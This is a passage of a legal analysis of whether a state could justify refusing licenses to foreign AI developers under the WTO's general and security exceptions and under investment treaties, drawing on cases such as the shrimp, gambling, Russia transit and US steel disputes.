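A can also reject an alternative that offers less protection than it has chosen. In the 2001 asbestos dispute, Canada argued that France could have allowed controlled use instead of banning asbestos. The Appellate Body held that controlled use would not achieve France's aim of halting the spread of the health risk. A could similarly decide to tolerate very little AI risk, and C could not then object that a weaker rule would be nearly as safe.

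### Why the gambling defense failed

The United States defended its ban on online betting as protection against money laundering, fraud, organized crime, and underage and compulsive gambling. The panel found evidence connecting online betting to each of these except organized crime. But it ruled that the ban was not necessary, because the United States had refused to consult Antigua about alternatives.

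The WTO's Appellate Body reversed that finding because nobody can know in advance what consultations will produce, so a panel cannot compare them with a ban. Antigua had proposed no other alternative that dealt with the particular risks of online betting, such as its speed and anonymity. The Appellate Body therefore accepted the ban as necessary, and added that the US promise of market access did not affect whether the ban was necessary.

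The defense failed on the opening clause. The United States claimed it treated domestic and foreign betting companies alike. Antigua named four American companies that took remote bets and, it said, had not been prosecuted, while an American court had convicted an Antiguan operator. The Appellate Body gave these few cases little weight without evidence of how many companies there were and why prosecutors had not pursued some of them.

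Antigua's other evidence was the Interstate Horseracing Act, which appeared to let American companies, but not foreign ones, take bets on horse races across state lines by telephone or online. The United States replied that this civil law could not override its criminal statutes. The panel was not persuaded, and the Appellate Body upheld its finding. This apparent exemption for one kind of betting was enough to defeat the defense. The United States had not argued, as a fallback, that any discrimination was justifiable.

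### How the United States repaired its shrimp ban

Sea turtles can drown in shrimp nets. Under a 1989 law, the United States banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting turtles. To be certified, most countries had to require their shrimp boats to use a device that lets turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban related to conserving natural resources, a looser test than necessity, but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly.

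American officials demanded essentially the same turtle-protection program everywhere, without asking whether it suited local conditions. They turned away shrimp caught in an uncertified country's waters even if the boat had used a turtle excluder device. The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had made no serious attempt to negotiate with the four complainants. It gave 14 countries around the Caribbean three years to adapt, and the rest four months. Countries applying for certification had no formal hearing or appeal, and those turned down received neither notice nor reasons.

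The United States kept the ban but rewrote its guidelines in 1999. A country could qualify with a different program if it was "comparable in effectiveness". Officials had to explain a preliminary refusal and consider the country's reply. Shrimp caught with the device could enter even from uncertified countries. The United States also helped pay for talks on a regional agreement for the Indian Ocean and Southeast Asia.

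In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the revised ban for as long as the United States kept making serious, good-faith efforts to reach an agreement. It rejected Malaysia's argument that the United States had to conclude the agreement, as well as its objection that the United States had set the conditions for access to its market unilaterally.

The gambling and shrimp rulings treat negotiation before a trade restriction differently, mainly because the gambling ruling on consultations concerned necessity, while the shrimp ruling concerned unequal treatment under the opening clause. So A does not need C's agreement before it protects itself, but it should not negotiate seriously with some governments about inspections while ignoring C.

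### The Inflation Reduction Act ruling

The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gives clean energy projects tax credits, with a bonus for projects that use American materials. To qualify for the bonus, a project must use only American structural steel and iron, and a share of its manufactured components, rising from 40% to 55%, must also be American. China challenged the bonus at the WTO (DS623). The United States did not deny that the bonus broke the rules on goods. Its only defense was that the bonus protected American public morals against Chinese conduct, including forced labor, theft, coercion and unfair competition.

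On January 30, 2026, the panel rejected this defense in a ruling that the United States has since appealed. *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* (Galbraith and Wu, 2026) reports that the panel accepted norms against theft and forced labor as public morals, but not the alleged norms against coercion and unfair competition. The defense failed mainly because the panel did not believe the United States had designed the bonus to protect any of these morals. The panel therefore did not consider necessity or the opening clause.

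The Act does not mention public morals. According to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), the panel also examined statements by senators and the secretaries of commerce and the treasury, and found that they had spoken about energy security, supply chains and domestic manufacturing. The US Trade Representative's office (USTR) used similar language after the ruling, promising to "support U.S. jobs and pursue economic and national security".

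The bonus's design also counted against the United States. A project built with Chinese steel still received the basic credit, which is hard to reconcile with moral disapproval. Steel from American allies did not qualify for the bonus, although the United States considered those countries like-minded on forced labor and theft. Even at the strictest threshold, 45% of a project's components could come from China.

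China also submitted evidence that the United States used subsidies and executive orders to pursue dominance in energy, AI and semiconductors. This made the panel doubt that Americans had a general moral objection to "non-market" conduct. Jingyuan Zhou concludes in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* that a government invoking public morals cannot itself engage in the conduct it condemns in other countries. *WTO Panel Rules Against U.S. Claim that Tariffs on Chinese Goods* (2021) reports that another panel rejected a public-morals defense of US tariffs on Chinese goods in 2020.

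A would have an easier task, since preventing deaths is a more obvious reason to license AI developers than protecting morals is to favor American steel. But a panel would still look for evidence of that purpose from before the dispute. Naidu describes an earlier case in which Colombia defended textile tariffs as a measure against money laundering. The panel gave little weight to Colombia's supporting statements because they all dated from after the dispute began. A should therefore record the risks that concern it when it writes the law, and should not promote the license as a way to help local developers win customers.

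### Whether refusing a license makes anyone safer

Showing that licensing developers reduces the risk is also difficult. In the gambling case, the Appellate Body accepted that a complete ban on remote betting necessarily reduces its problems to some extent. Refusing a developer a license keeps its services away from customers in A, but how much safer that makes people depends on how the harm would happen.

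If people in A might use the model to plan an attack, the refusal removes one source of help. This matters little if they can download an equally capable model for free. If thieves might steal the model's weights, the refusal can keep copies out of A's data center, but the developer still has copies in C. If the developer might lose control of a system that it is training in C, a refusal by A has almost no direct effect.

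A could reply that losing its market would push the developer, or C's government, toward safer practices. This argument is legally difficult because the Appellate Body criticized the original shrimp ban for working mainly as pressure on other governments. The 2001 ruling helps A because it allows a state to make access to its market depend on another state's policies. A would still need evidence that the pressure was likely to work.

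Trager and colleagues point to aviation, where accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 even though passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. This suggests that international safety regimes can work, but aircraft also improved greatly over those 75 years, and the figures do not isolate the effect of licensing airlines.

Better evidence would compare what a novice can do with the refused model and with models already available in A. On theft of model weights, A could show that professional hackers fail against developers that meet its security conditions but succeed against those that don't. Over time, it could compare serious incidents at licensed and unlicensed developers, if it can find out about incidents at the unlicensed ones.

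A state does not have to wait for years of data to justify a restriction. In a 2007 dispute over Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tires, the Appellate Body accepted that a state may rely on projections, or on reasoning from hypotheses that it has tested and supported with evidence. But it also said that a measure as restrictive as an import ban must contribute materially to its purpose. A license refusal that shuts a developer out completely would probably face a similar requirement.

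### Relying on a catastrophe that experts dispute

Experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction, and there are no past cases from which to calculate the probability. C could argue that A is restricting trade on the basis of speculation.

The worst precedent for A is a dispute over medicines. Turkey paid part of the price of certain drugs only if the manufacturer promised to produce them in Turkey. It argued that relying too much on imports could cause long-term shortages. A panel rejected this health defense in 2022, partly because it considered the risk "theoretical, abstract and hypothetical", and arbitrators upheld the result on appeal.

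Weihuan Zhou (2023) criticizes both the panel's and the arbitrators' decisions in *Turkey*. Earlier rulings required only that the measure be capable of serving its purpose, and left harder questions for the necessity test. The panel instead referred to a "substantial degree of probability" and rejected evidence of past shortages and of export limits during the COVID-19 pandemic. The arbitrators said the panel had not applied such a high standard and had left room for weaker proof of risk. Zhou replies that the arbitrators, by not rejecting the panel's approach, implied that some governments might have to meet that standard.

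If panels required a substantial probability of harm, states could rarely act against rare disasters. A government can reasonably prepare for an event with a 1% chance of killing millions of people. The severity of the harm helps A show that the interest is important, but it cannot prove that the risk exists.

The asbestos ruling is more helpful to A. The Appellate Body held that a state does not have to quantify a health risk, and that it may rely in good faith on respected scientists who disagree with the majority. But the evidence in that case that asbestos causes cancer was strong, and the parties mostly disagreed about whether people could use it safely. A panel would have to extend the ruling to cover extinction from AI, a harm that has never happened.

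A country can avoid much of this difficulty by relying on dangers it can demonstrate. It might show, for example, that a model gives novices substantial help with growing a dangerous virus, or can break into the software that runs a hospital. A panel could accept such evidence without deciding whether AI might end humanity.

### Less restrictive alternatives

C's most obvious suggestion is for A to test models rather than license developers. A could then keep out a dangerous model and let the developer sell its others. This is a strong argument when the danger appears as customers use a model, and A would have to explain why it should bar a company's translation tool because the company's most advanced model failed a test.

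A can best reply that testing a model before release does not prevent theft during training or risky in-house use, and cannot certify that the model is safe. A therefore also needs to know whether the developer has good security and reports incidents honestly. That need justifies some control over developers, but it does not automatically justify refusing a license. C could propose a conditional license that requires the developer to fix its security and, until then, to sell only approved models.

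If A excludes all developers from non-parties, C could propose individual licensing with outside inspections as an alternative. A could reject this if C's laws forbid foreign inspectors, or if inspecting a data center in C would be prohibitively expensive. A could not assume that either obstacle exists when a developer has offered to let inspectors in. If the inspections would give A the protection it wants, A would probably have to accept the offer.

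### Leniency toward domestic developers

The horse-racing exemption shows the risk of making exceptions for domestic companies. Suppose A requires foreign developers to pass a safety test but automatically licenses local companies that were already in business. C could prove unequal treatment from the text of the law, without statistics. A few cases in which inspectors failed to pursue local offenders would be much weaker evidence.

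A could make some exceptions without losing its defense, and they are easiest to defend if the reason for them relates to safety. It could exempt small developers whose models are far too weak to cause the harm it fears, as long as equally small foreign developers also qualified. It could also give companies time to adapt, but it should not give local developers three years and foreign ones four months.

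A government can consistently pay for AI research and require developers to be safe, just as it can support an airline and ground its unsafe planes. C might cite the Inflation Reduction Act case to argue that A cannot call AI dangerous while subsidizing its own AI industry, but the comparison is weak because the panel used American industrial policy to question whether Americans really had a moral norm against such policy. The subsidies would hurt A's defense more if officials had described the license as part of the same plan to gain market share.

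### Applying the test to the three refusals

A would have the most trouble defending a refusal based only on C's absence from the AI agreement. A developer from C may have the same safeguards as a licensed competitor, just as some of the banned shrimp came from boats that used the turtle device. To have a realistic chance of defending its restriction, A should accept different safety systems that work equally well and let developers from C qualify individually through inspections. It should also negotiate seriously with C and give rejected applicants reasons and an appeal.

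A could not easily defend favoring member states by citing its duties under the AI agreement. In the tire dispute, Brazil exempted imports from its partners in a regional trade bloc because a tribunal of the bloc had ruled against it. The Appellate Body found the resulting discrimination unjustifiable because the reason for the exemption had nothing to do with protecting health. A would have to show that membership makes developers safer, for instance because only members admit inspectors.

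If A fears that a rival government could control the developer, A would need to link that control to a listed harm, such as an order to sabotage hospitals through the developer's software. C could suggest milder protections, such as independent control of the subsidiary or a ban on using the service in critical infrastructure. A's defense would also be weaker if it licensed developers from another country whose government had the same powers over them. Galbraith and Wu think the failure of the public-morals defense may lead governments to rely more on the security exception, where panels defer more to the state.

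The failed safety evaluation is A's best case under the general exceptions, provided that the test measures a real danger and local developers who fail it also lose their licenses. A would then have evidence about this developer, and excluding its dangerous model would contribute directly to safety. The weak point is that the refusal may be too broad. If only one model failed and the developer's security was sound, C could argue that A should have excluded that model and licensed the developer to sell the rest.

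## Whether a state can judge its own security needs at the WTO

If A cannot justify its refusal under the general exceptions, it may turn to the security exceptions in Article XXI of GATT and Article XIV bis of GATS. Governments disagree about how far these articles let a state decide for itself whether its security justifies a measure. On the US reading, A could defend any refusal by declaring that its security required it. WTO panels have instead asked states to prove certain facts, and a state that is merely competing with another over AI may be unable to do so.

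### What the two articles cover

The GATS security exception, in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, closely follows the GATT article, which governments wrote almost fifty years earlier. Both let a state take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in three circumstances: nuclear materials, military supply, and war or another emergency. Separate paragraphs cover secret information and the United Nations Charter.

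| Part | Goods (GATT XXI) | Services (GATS XIV bis) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A member may withhold what it considers too sensitive to disclose | Same |
| Nuclear materials | Action relating to "fissionable materials or the materials from which they are derived" | Adds "fusionable" materials |
| Military supply | Action relating to arms traffic, or to trade in other goods "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment" | Action relating to services supplied "for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment"; no mention of arms |
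| War or emergency | Action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations" | Same |
| UN Charter | Action to meet Charter obligations to maintain peace and security | Same |
| Reporting | No duty in the article | Members must inform the WTO's services council of such measures and of their end |

The paragraph on the UN Charter does not contain the words "it considers", so a state relying on it would need an actual obligation, most likely from a Security Council resolution on AI.

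In *Security exceptions under the GATS*, Hrynkiv and Delimatsis (2020) call the services article a "broad carve-out" because it applies to every duty in the treaty. Neither security article includes the ban on arbitrary discrimination that opens the general exceptions. If the exception applies, A may therefore shut out developers from C while licensing similar ones from elsewhere.

The dispute is about which parts of the sentence the words "which it considers" apply to. They could apply only to "necessary", so that A decides whether a refusal is needed. They could also let A decide what its essential security interests are. On the widest reading, A also decides whether an emergency exists.

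### Russia's roads and railways

The first WTO panel to interpret the security exception rejected the widest reading of it, but Russia, which had argued for that reading, won the case. In 2014 Ukraine's new government chose closer ties with the European Union, Russia annexed Crimea, and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. From January 2016 Russia required Ukrainian goods travelling to Kazakhstan by road or rail to detour through Belarus, and in July it banned some of this traffic. Ukraine complained that Russia had broken GATT's rules on transit. Russia did not contest the details but argued that the panel had no jurisdiction because Russia had invoked the security exception.

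The WTO panel in *Russia* (2019) found that it had jurisdiction. The three listed circumstances limit a state's discretion. If a state could decide for itself whether they existed, they would serve no purpose, and a member could escape its trade duties by "a mere expression of the unilateral will". The panel also thought that an outsider can establish whether there is a war or an emergency, and whether a state acted during it.

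The WTO panel in Ukraine's transit dispute with Russia defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they affect defense, military interests, or law and public order. By December 2016, the UN General Assembly had recognized that the situation in Ukraine involved armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel readily found that an emergency existed. It considered who had caused the emergency irrelevant, so even a state that provokes a crisis may be able to rely on the security exception.

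A state may generally define its own essential security interests, as long as it does so in good faith and does not just relabel trade interests as security interests. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely the state must explain those interests. Russia explained very little. It asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighboring country, and when the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia pointed to a Ukrainian trade report that mentioned the annexation of Crimea. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the fighting was so close to the border.

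Finally, the panel asked whether the restrictions were too remote from the emergency to be plausibly seen as protecting Russia's security. It found that they were not, because they concerned traffic across the border with Ukraine. Russia alone could decide whether the restrictions were necessary, so Ukraine could not win by proposing a milder measure, although a complainant can do so under the general exceptions.

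### A pirate broadcaster in Saudi Arabia

A year later, another panel accepted that a state faced an emergency but still ruled against it. On June 5, 2017, Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. The Qatari broadcaster beIN then could not find Saudi lawyers to defend its copyrights. A pirate service called beoutQ was showing beIN's programs, and the Saudi authorities did not prosecute it. Qatar complained under TRIPS, the intellectual property treaty, whose security exception contains the same emergency clause.

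*International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints much of the 2020 ruling. The panel turned the reasoning of the Russian case into four questions: whether there was an emergency, whether Saudi Arabia acted during it, whether it had stated its security interests clearly enough, and whether its measures were plausibly connected to those interests.

The emergency was harder to establish here than in Ukraine, because there was no fighting. Saudi Arabia argued that cutting all ties was itself the ultimate sign of an emergency. Japan objected that this was circular, since a government could create an emergency by its own decision and then use it as an excuse. The panel gave great weight to the break in relations, but it also relied on the accusations of terrorism and on similar steps by other governments. It accepted "the dangers of terrorism and extremism"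 as an adequate description of Saudi Arabia's interests.

The panel held that the exception covered only one of the two Saudi measures. Keeping lawyers away from beIN qualified because it fit a general policy of ending contact with Qataris. Prosecuting beoutQ, however, would not have required contact with any Qatari. The piracy also hurt rights holders outside Qatar, including FIFA and England's Premier League, and several of them had sent the Saudi authorities evidence. The panel found no plausible connection between tolerating piracy and preventing terrorism, so the exception did not cover the failure to prosecute. Saudi Arabia appealed, but relations later resumed and Qatar ended the dispute in April 2022. WTO members never adopted the report.

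Once A had proved an emergency, it would not have to show much more to satisfy the four questions. If A refused C's developers for fear of sabotage and also stopped enforcing C's software patents, the refusal would probably pass, but the patent measure might not, because allowing patent infringement does nothing to prevent sabotage.

### American tariffs and Hong Kong labels

The United States lost both 2022 cases because it could not show an emergency. In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum, arguing that imports weakened industries that national defense depends on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged the tariffs. The United States argued that the exception was self-judging, and pointed to worldwide excess capacity in steel and aluminum. In *US—Steel and Aluminium Products*, the panel held that an emergency requires critical or serious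 international tensions, and that excess capacity was an economic problem that did not reach this level.

The other case, *US—Origin Marking*, began after China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020. The United States decided that the territory was no longer sufficiently autonomous and required its exports to be marked "China". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained. The United States cited the erosion of democracy and human rights in Hong Kong.

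The panel accepted that the United States and other governments were deeply concerned. But it described an emergency as a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states, and found that relations had not reached that point. Trade and much other cooperation with Hong Kong had continued.

Neither ruling addressed the questions that panels leave mostly to the state, such as which interests are essential and whether a measure is necessary. The United States rejected both rulings and kept its tariffs. It also appealed to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear cases, which left the rulings without legal effect. A can still use them to predict what a future panel is likely to ask.

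### The American case for self-judgment

The US position is much older than these defeats. In a December 2025 report on WTO reform, the United States (2025) said it had claimed a sovereign right to protect its essential security for more than 70 years, and that many other members had said the same when others questioned their measures. It calls judgments about a country's security interests, and about the action needed to protect them, "subjective assessments that only a Member may make on behalf of its society".

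The textual argument is that "which it considers" governs everything after it, including the list. The panel in the Russian case conceded that the grammar allows this reading. As a third party in that dispute, the United States also called national security questions political matters "not susceptible for review or capable of resolution" at the WTO, according to *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024).

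On March 23, 2026, days before a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, the United States proposed that WTO members adopt an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions in GATT, GATS and TRIPS (*Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*, 2026). Each member would decide for itself whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists. If a member invoked the exception in a dispute, the panel would not review either decision and would write a report only "to note the invocation".

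The paper also argues on practical grounds that litigation over security is futile, because no government will withdraw a measure it believes it needs, and that hearing such cases turns a trade organization into a place for political battles. It points out that many bilateral and regional trade agreements, even between close allies, already leave judgments about security needs to governments.

The steel tariffs survived the ruling against them, which supports the argument about futility. If A truly believes that C could use a developer to attack it, losing at the WTO will not persuade A to license the developer. But a ruling can still influence whether other governments think A has abused the exception, and it can affect C's negotiations over compensation. The prospect of review may also discourage governments from inventing security reasons.

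### What the drafters wanted in 1947

The simplest objection to the US reading is that it makes GATT's list of circumstances pointless. Negotiators who want a fully self-judging clause can leave the list out, as the United States, Mexico and Canada did in the USMCA. Article 32.2 of that agreement covers whatever measures a party "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and names no circumstances. The EU's agreement with Canada keeps a list much like GATT's. The USMCA therefore supports the American claim about some later treaties, but it also suggests that GATT's clause has a different meaning.

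The drafting history mostly supports the same conclusion. American officials wrote the first version of the exception for the charter of a planned International Trade Organization, and GATT took over the wording. The panel in the Russian case drew on the historian Kenneth Vandevelde's study of the US delegation's internal papers. In July 1947 the delegation argued over whether each country could interpret the exception for itself, as the War Department's representative wanted. Another delegate preferred no charter to one that any country could escape on the pretext of security. The delegation voted for some outside review.

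Later that month a Dutch delegate asked what counted as an emergency in international relations. He worried that the Netherlands could claim an emergency because the peace treaties were still unsigned, and use that to protect its farmers. The American delegate answered that the drafters had in mind the years before the United States entered the Second World War, when it already tightly controlled its imports and exports. He said that an exception for any measure relating to security "would permit anything under the sun", and warned against "measures which really have a commercial purpose".

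One exchange helps the United States. When Australia asked whether countries could still bring complaints against security measures, the same delegate said that nobody could claim that a member acting under the article was violating the charter, though an injured country could still seek "redress of some kind". American officials have since based a proposal on this idea. But the delegate was describing an action that complied with the article's terms, and he did not say who decides whether it complies.

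Later practice does not resolve the question. The panel reviewed what governments had said about the exception since 1949 and found no common understanding. It noted that most governments invoking the emergency clause were in armed conflict or acute crisis, which suggests restraint, but gave this no legal weight. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* goes further, arguing that decades of practice do not support complete self-judgment.

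### Objections from other members

Some WTO members see an inconsistency in the American reform plan. Members can currently declare themselves developing countries and claim more lenient treatment. The United States wants to replace these declarations with objective criteria, yet it wants no objective test for security. Developing countries have the most reason to raise this objection. The United States replied in its 2025 report that development is measurable, while security is a matter of judgment. That distinction is reasonable for deciding which interests are essential, but it works less well for deciding whether a war or an emergency exists, because outsiders can observe that.

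Smaller economies also have a practical reason to want review. If a large economy shuts out their companies and cites security, they can rarely retaliate hard enough to make it reverse the decision. But developing countries disagree about review. In the Saudi case, Brazil agreed that an emergency is an objective fact, while Bahrain sided with the United States. China argued in the Russian case that the panel could review the exception but should use "extreme caution". Russia accepted in the Saudi case that panels can decide whether there is an emergency, which it had denied a few years earlier.

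### Compensation and other compromises

In December 2024, under President Biden, the United States had offered a compromise. It also sought an interpretation that would keep panels from reviewing security decisions, but it left the injured country a remedy. C could bring a non-violation claim, in which it would concede that A broke no rule but ask for compensation because A's action took away a benefit that C could reasonably expect. A would keep its measure, and C could restore the balance by withdrawing some of the trade benefits it gives A. The IELP Blog post *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* asks whether the Trump administration still accepts this remedy, which the March 2026 paper does not mention.

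| Question | Panels, 2019–2022 | US paper, December 2024 | US paper, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a war or emergency? | The panel decides | The state decides | The state decides |
| Is the measure necessary? | The state decides, if the link is plausible | The state decides | The state decides |
| What can the other country claim? | A breach, if the exception fails | Compensation without a breach | Not stated |

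The compromise offers less for AI services than it appears to, because under GATS a non-violation claim must concern a benefit from a commitment in A's schedule. C could seek compensation if A had committed to open its computer services market, but not if A's schedule were empty, even if A licensed developers from every other country.

The European Union proposed a more demanding form of review in the Russian case. A government would have to explain why it considers its measure necessary, and a panel would check, with deference, whether the measure can protect the security interest. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* asks whether the law should consider how a state protects itself as well as when. At present the exception does not restrict the choice of instrument. If panels could review that choice, they might ask why A banned a developer outright instead of only keeping it out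 of power plants and government offices.

The US proposal was unlikely to succeed in Yaoundé. Kanth (2026), in *US unveils "maximalist" WTO reform agenda on eve of MC14*, reported that Washington had added essential security to its demands just before the conference. An authoritative interpretation needs the support of three-quarters of the WTO's 166 members, and the conference ended on March 30, apparently without one. In May the US ambassador, Barloon (2026), in *WTO General Council Meeting*, told other governments he was disappointed that they "could not deliver on key outcomes". Until members agree on something else, a panel hearing C's complaint would probably start from the four rulings.

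### Rivalry over AI as an emergency

Competition over AI would not by itself be an emergency under the panels' test, even though governments often describe it as a race that will decide which countries are secure. Soprana reached the same conclusion about competition for AI leadership. The steel ruling supports her, since the United States could not turn an economic problem into an emergency by connecting it to defense. If A and C keep embassies in each other's capitals and trade normally in everything except AI, A's position resembles the American position on Hong Kong.

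A would need evidence of a wider crisis, though the crisis need not have started over AI. Warships confronting each other over disputed territory could show latent armed conflict. Repeated attacks by C's intelligence services on A's power grid might show heightened tension that affects public order. A panel would also consider how other governments reacted, because UN resolutions and foreign sanctions helped establish that the situation in Ukraine was an emergency.

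If A can prove such a crisis, it can fairly easily defend refusing the developer on the ground that C's government could control the developer. A would have to say what it fears, for instance that C could order the developer to steal government data or disable hospital software. A would have to explain more than Russia did, because an AI crisis would probably be further from war than the conflict in Ukraine. A would not have to prove that C had ever given such an order, or that independent management of the subsidiary would not be enough of a safeguard.

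A may also keep intelligence reports secret under the paragraph on information. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* notes that no panel has explained how this right affects a state's duty to justify itself. A could reduce this difficulty by disclosing the law that lets C command its companies, while withholding how A learned of a particular plan.

A refusal based only on C's absence from the AI agreement is hard to justify under the security exception. Many non-parties may be on good terms with A, so a rule that excludes all of them is not plausibly a response to a crisis with one. A would have a stronger case if it refused developers from C specifically and gave the crisis as its reason.

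C might also argue that A did not act "in time of" an emergency if A passed its licensing law before relations worsened. A could answer that the relevant action is the refusal, which came later. The Saudi panel was not strict about dates when a measure was continuing. A should still review the refusal once relations recover, because the exception may no longer apply.

### Developers with military customers

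The clause on military supply is attractive to a state defending AI licensing because it does not require an emergency. Many developers sell to armed forces. In mid-2025, for example, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If the developer from C had a similar contract with C's army, A could argue that the developer provisions a military establishment.

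C would answer that the clause concerns the purpose of the service, not its supplier's other activities. A model serves a military purpose when it plans supply routes for C's army, but not when a bakery in A uses it to write advertisements. The panel in the Russian case read "relating to" as requiring a close and genuine relationship between a measure and its aim, and keeping the developer's chatbot from bakeries has little to do with provisioning an army.

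A's best reply relies on the word "indirectly". A can argue that income from its market pays for research that also improves the military version, and that its users may supply data to train that version. This is probably true of some companies, but the same argument would justify a ban on nearly all trade, because almost any large firm in C helps C's army somehow, if only by paying taxes. A has a better case if the developer works mainly for the military, or if that army would use the data center that A is being asked to license.

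The clause refers to "a military establishment" without specifying whose, so State A could also use it to control who supplies its own forces. That would justify keeping the developer out of A's defense ministry, and perhaps out of the companies that serve it, but a developer license covers the whole market.

### China's complaint about chip controls

A dispute over chips could have been the first real test of military supply in AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment, partly to slow China's development of military AI. On December 12, China requested WTO consultations (case DS615). According to the WTO, the complaint also covers "related services and technologies". Semafor's *China files lawsuit against US over chip export controls* quotes China's commerce ministry as calling the case "a necessary way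 to defend China's legitimate interests". The United States responded that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security.

Since GATT generally bans export restrictions, the United States would probably have to defend its chip export controls under GATT's security exception, which covers goods that supply a military establishment even indirectly. It could argue that the same chips train commercial chatbots and military systems, and that it cannot track where they end up. China could reply that the controls also keep chips from companies with no military customers. A panel would then have to decide how much civilian trade a state may block to keep chips from military users, which is very close to A's problem with the developer.

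No panel has had the chance to rule on the dispute. Third World Network explained at the time that China could ask for a panel if the talks failed. Almost four years later it apparently has not, and the dispute seems to remain at the consultation stage. China may see little to gain from a ruling that the United States would ignore. China also restricts exports of materials such as gallium on security grounds, and a narrow reading of the security exception could make those restrictions harder to defend.

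### Fear of a future catastrophe

A might argue that AI itself is the emergency, because a developer anywhere could lose control of a dangerous system. The clause's wording makes this argument difficult. A state must act "in time of" an emergency, so the emergency must already exist, not just be forecast. It must also be an emergency in *international relations*, and a laboratory accident in C could kill people in A without any quarrel between the two governments.

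The drafting history gives A a partial answer. The American delegate gave the example of a country that protected itself before it was at war, and A could argue that it is in the same position and that waiting for the disaster would defeat the purpose. But A would have only expert warnings, which other experts dispute, whereas the United States in 1940 could point to a war already under way in Europe.

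The argument would be stronger if the danger had started to affect relations between states. Suppose C's government refused all inspections while secretly building a system that its own scientists considered uncontrollable, and A's neighbors began to mobilize troops in response. That would be heightened tension in the panels' sense, caused by fear of AI. An AI system that had already crippled hospitals in several countries could also create the instability the panels described, although a panel might still ask whether governments were in conflict over it.

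The clause on nuclear materials offers a narrower defense that doesn't require an emergency. If the developer's model gave detailed help with enriching uranium, A could argue that restricting that ability relates to fissionable materials. The connection would be close if A required the developer to block such answers, and weaker if A banned all of the developer's products. The list has no equivalent clause for biological weapons, although many safety evaluations test whether models can help with them.

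The general exceptions are therefore A's main defence when a developer fails a safety evaluation that domestic firms also face, and under them A can rely directly on protecting life and health. A could invoke the security exception as well, but a panel might doubt its good faith if it had run the evaluation as an ordinary safety test and mentioned its essential security interests only after C complained.

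## Whether a refused developer can win an investment treaty claim

Winning at the WTO would not protect A from a claim by the developer. If A and C have an investment treaty, the developer can take A to arbitration, and the arbitrators will apply that treaty instead of GATS or GATT. The developer has to show that it owned something in A that the treaty protects and that A broke one of the treaty's standards, but not that A's schedule of commitments covers AI. It has a realistic chance if A closed its existing business through an unfair procedure. A developer that never entered A has very little to claim for.

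### Which developers have a treaty to use

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers, negotiated over an investment treaty for years but never concluded one. A Chinese developer that the United States refused to license could therefore not bring a treaty claim as a Chinese investor, and an American developer would have the same problem in China. The United States also has no bilateral investment treaty with the United Kingdom, France or Germany, while China has treaties with most European countries.

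A company can sometimes use another country's treaty by owning its business through a subsidiary in that country. A Chinese developer that owned its business in A through a Dutch company might be able to rely on a treaty between the Netherlands and A, but it would have to set up the Dutch company before the dispute was foreseeable. The tobacco company Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary after Australia announced plain packaging for cigarettes, and in 2015 a tribunal dismissed its claim as an abuse of rights.

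The treaty must also allow arbitration of the particular complaint. Some of China's older treaties let investors arbitrate only the amount of compensation for an expropriation, which would exclude most complaints about an unfair licensing procedure.

### Owning something in A

Most treaties define an investment broadly, as "every kind of asset" or similar, and list examples such as shares, property and intellectual property. The developer's subsidiary and data center easily qualify. Many claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that administers arbitration. Its tribunals usually also ask whether the investor contributed money or assets, took a risk, stayed for some time and contributed to the host state's economy. A data center with customers on multiyear contracts should meet all four conditions.

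Sales from servers in C are much harder to protect. Lightfoot and colleagues describe a claim against the United States by Apotex, a Canadian maker of generic drugs that had prepared its products in Canada to meet American pharmaceutical rules. The tribunal held that this work was not an investment in the United States and that exporting the drugs was only cross-border trade. A developer that tests its model in C to satisfy A's licensing authority, and then sells access online, is in much the same position, because its spending on compliance, however large, takes place in C.

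Other tribunals have been more generous. One accepted a French bank's loans to borrowers in the Dominican Republic as investments there, although the money came from France. Another accepted a Swiss company's services to the Philippines, most of which it performed abroad, because its liaison office in the country coordinated much of the work. A developer with a small sales office in A could rely on these cases. Lightfoot and colleagues warn that a tribunal may see a developer with only a website and paying users in A as a trader and not an investor. Such a developer could argue that its users' data is an investment, but no published award has decided this, and many countries do not treat data as property.

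The developer from C has a subsidiary and also sells directly from abroad. It could claim for the value of the subsidiary and the data center, including the subsidiary's lost profits. It probably could not recover what the parent would have earned from direct online sales.

Some treaties, such as the 2008 treaty between the United States and Rwanda, list licenses and permits among protected assets. This helps a developer if A revokes its license. But if A rejects its application, the developer never held the license, so it must claim for something else that the refusal damaged.

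### Entering the market and staying in it

Most investment treaties protect a business only after the host state has admitted it. The treaty between Hong Kong and Sweden, published by the Hong Kong Department of Justice, is typical. Each side must admit the other's investors, "subject to its right to exercise powers conferred by its laws". Under such a clause, A can apply its licensing law to newcomers with little legal risk.

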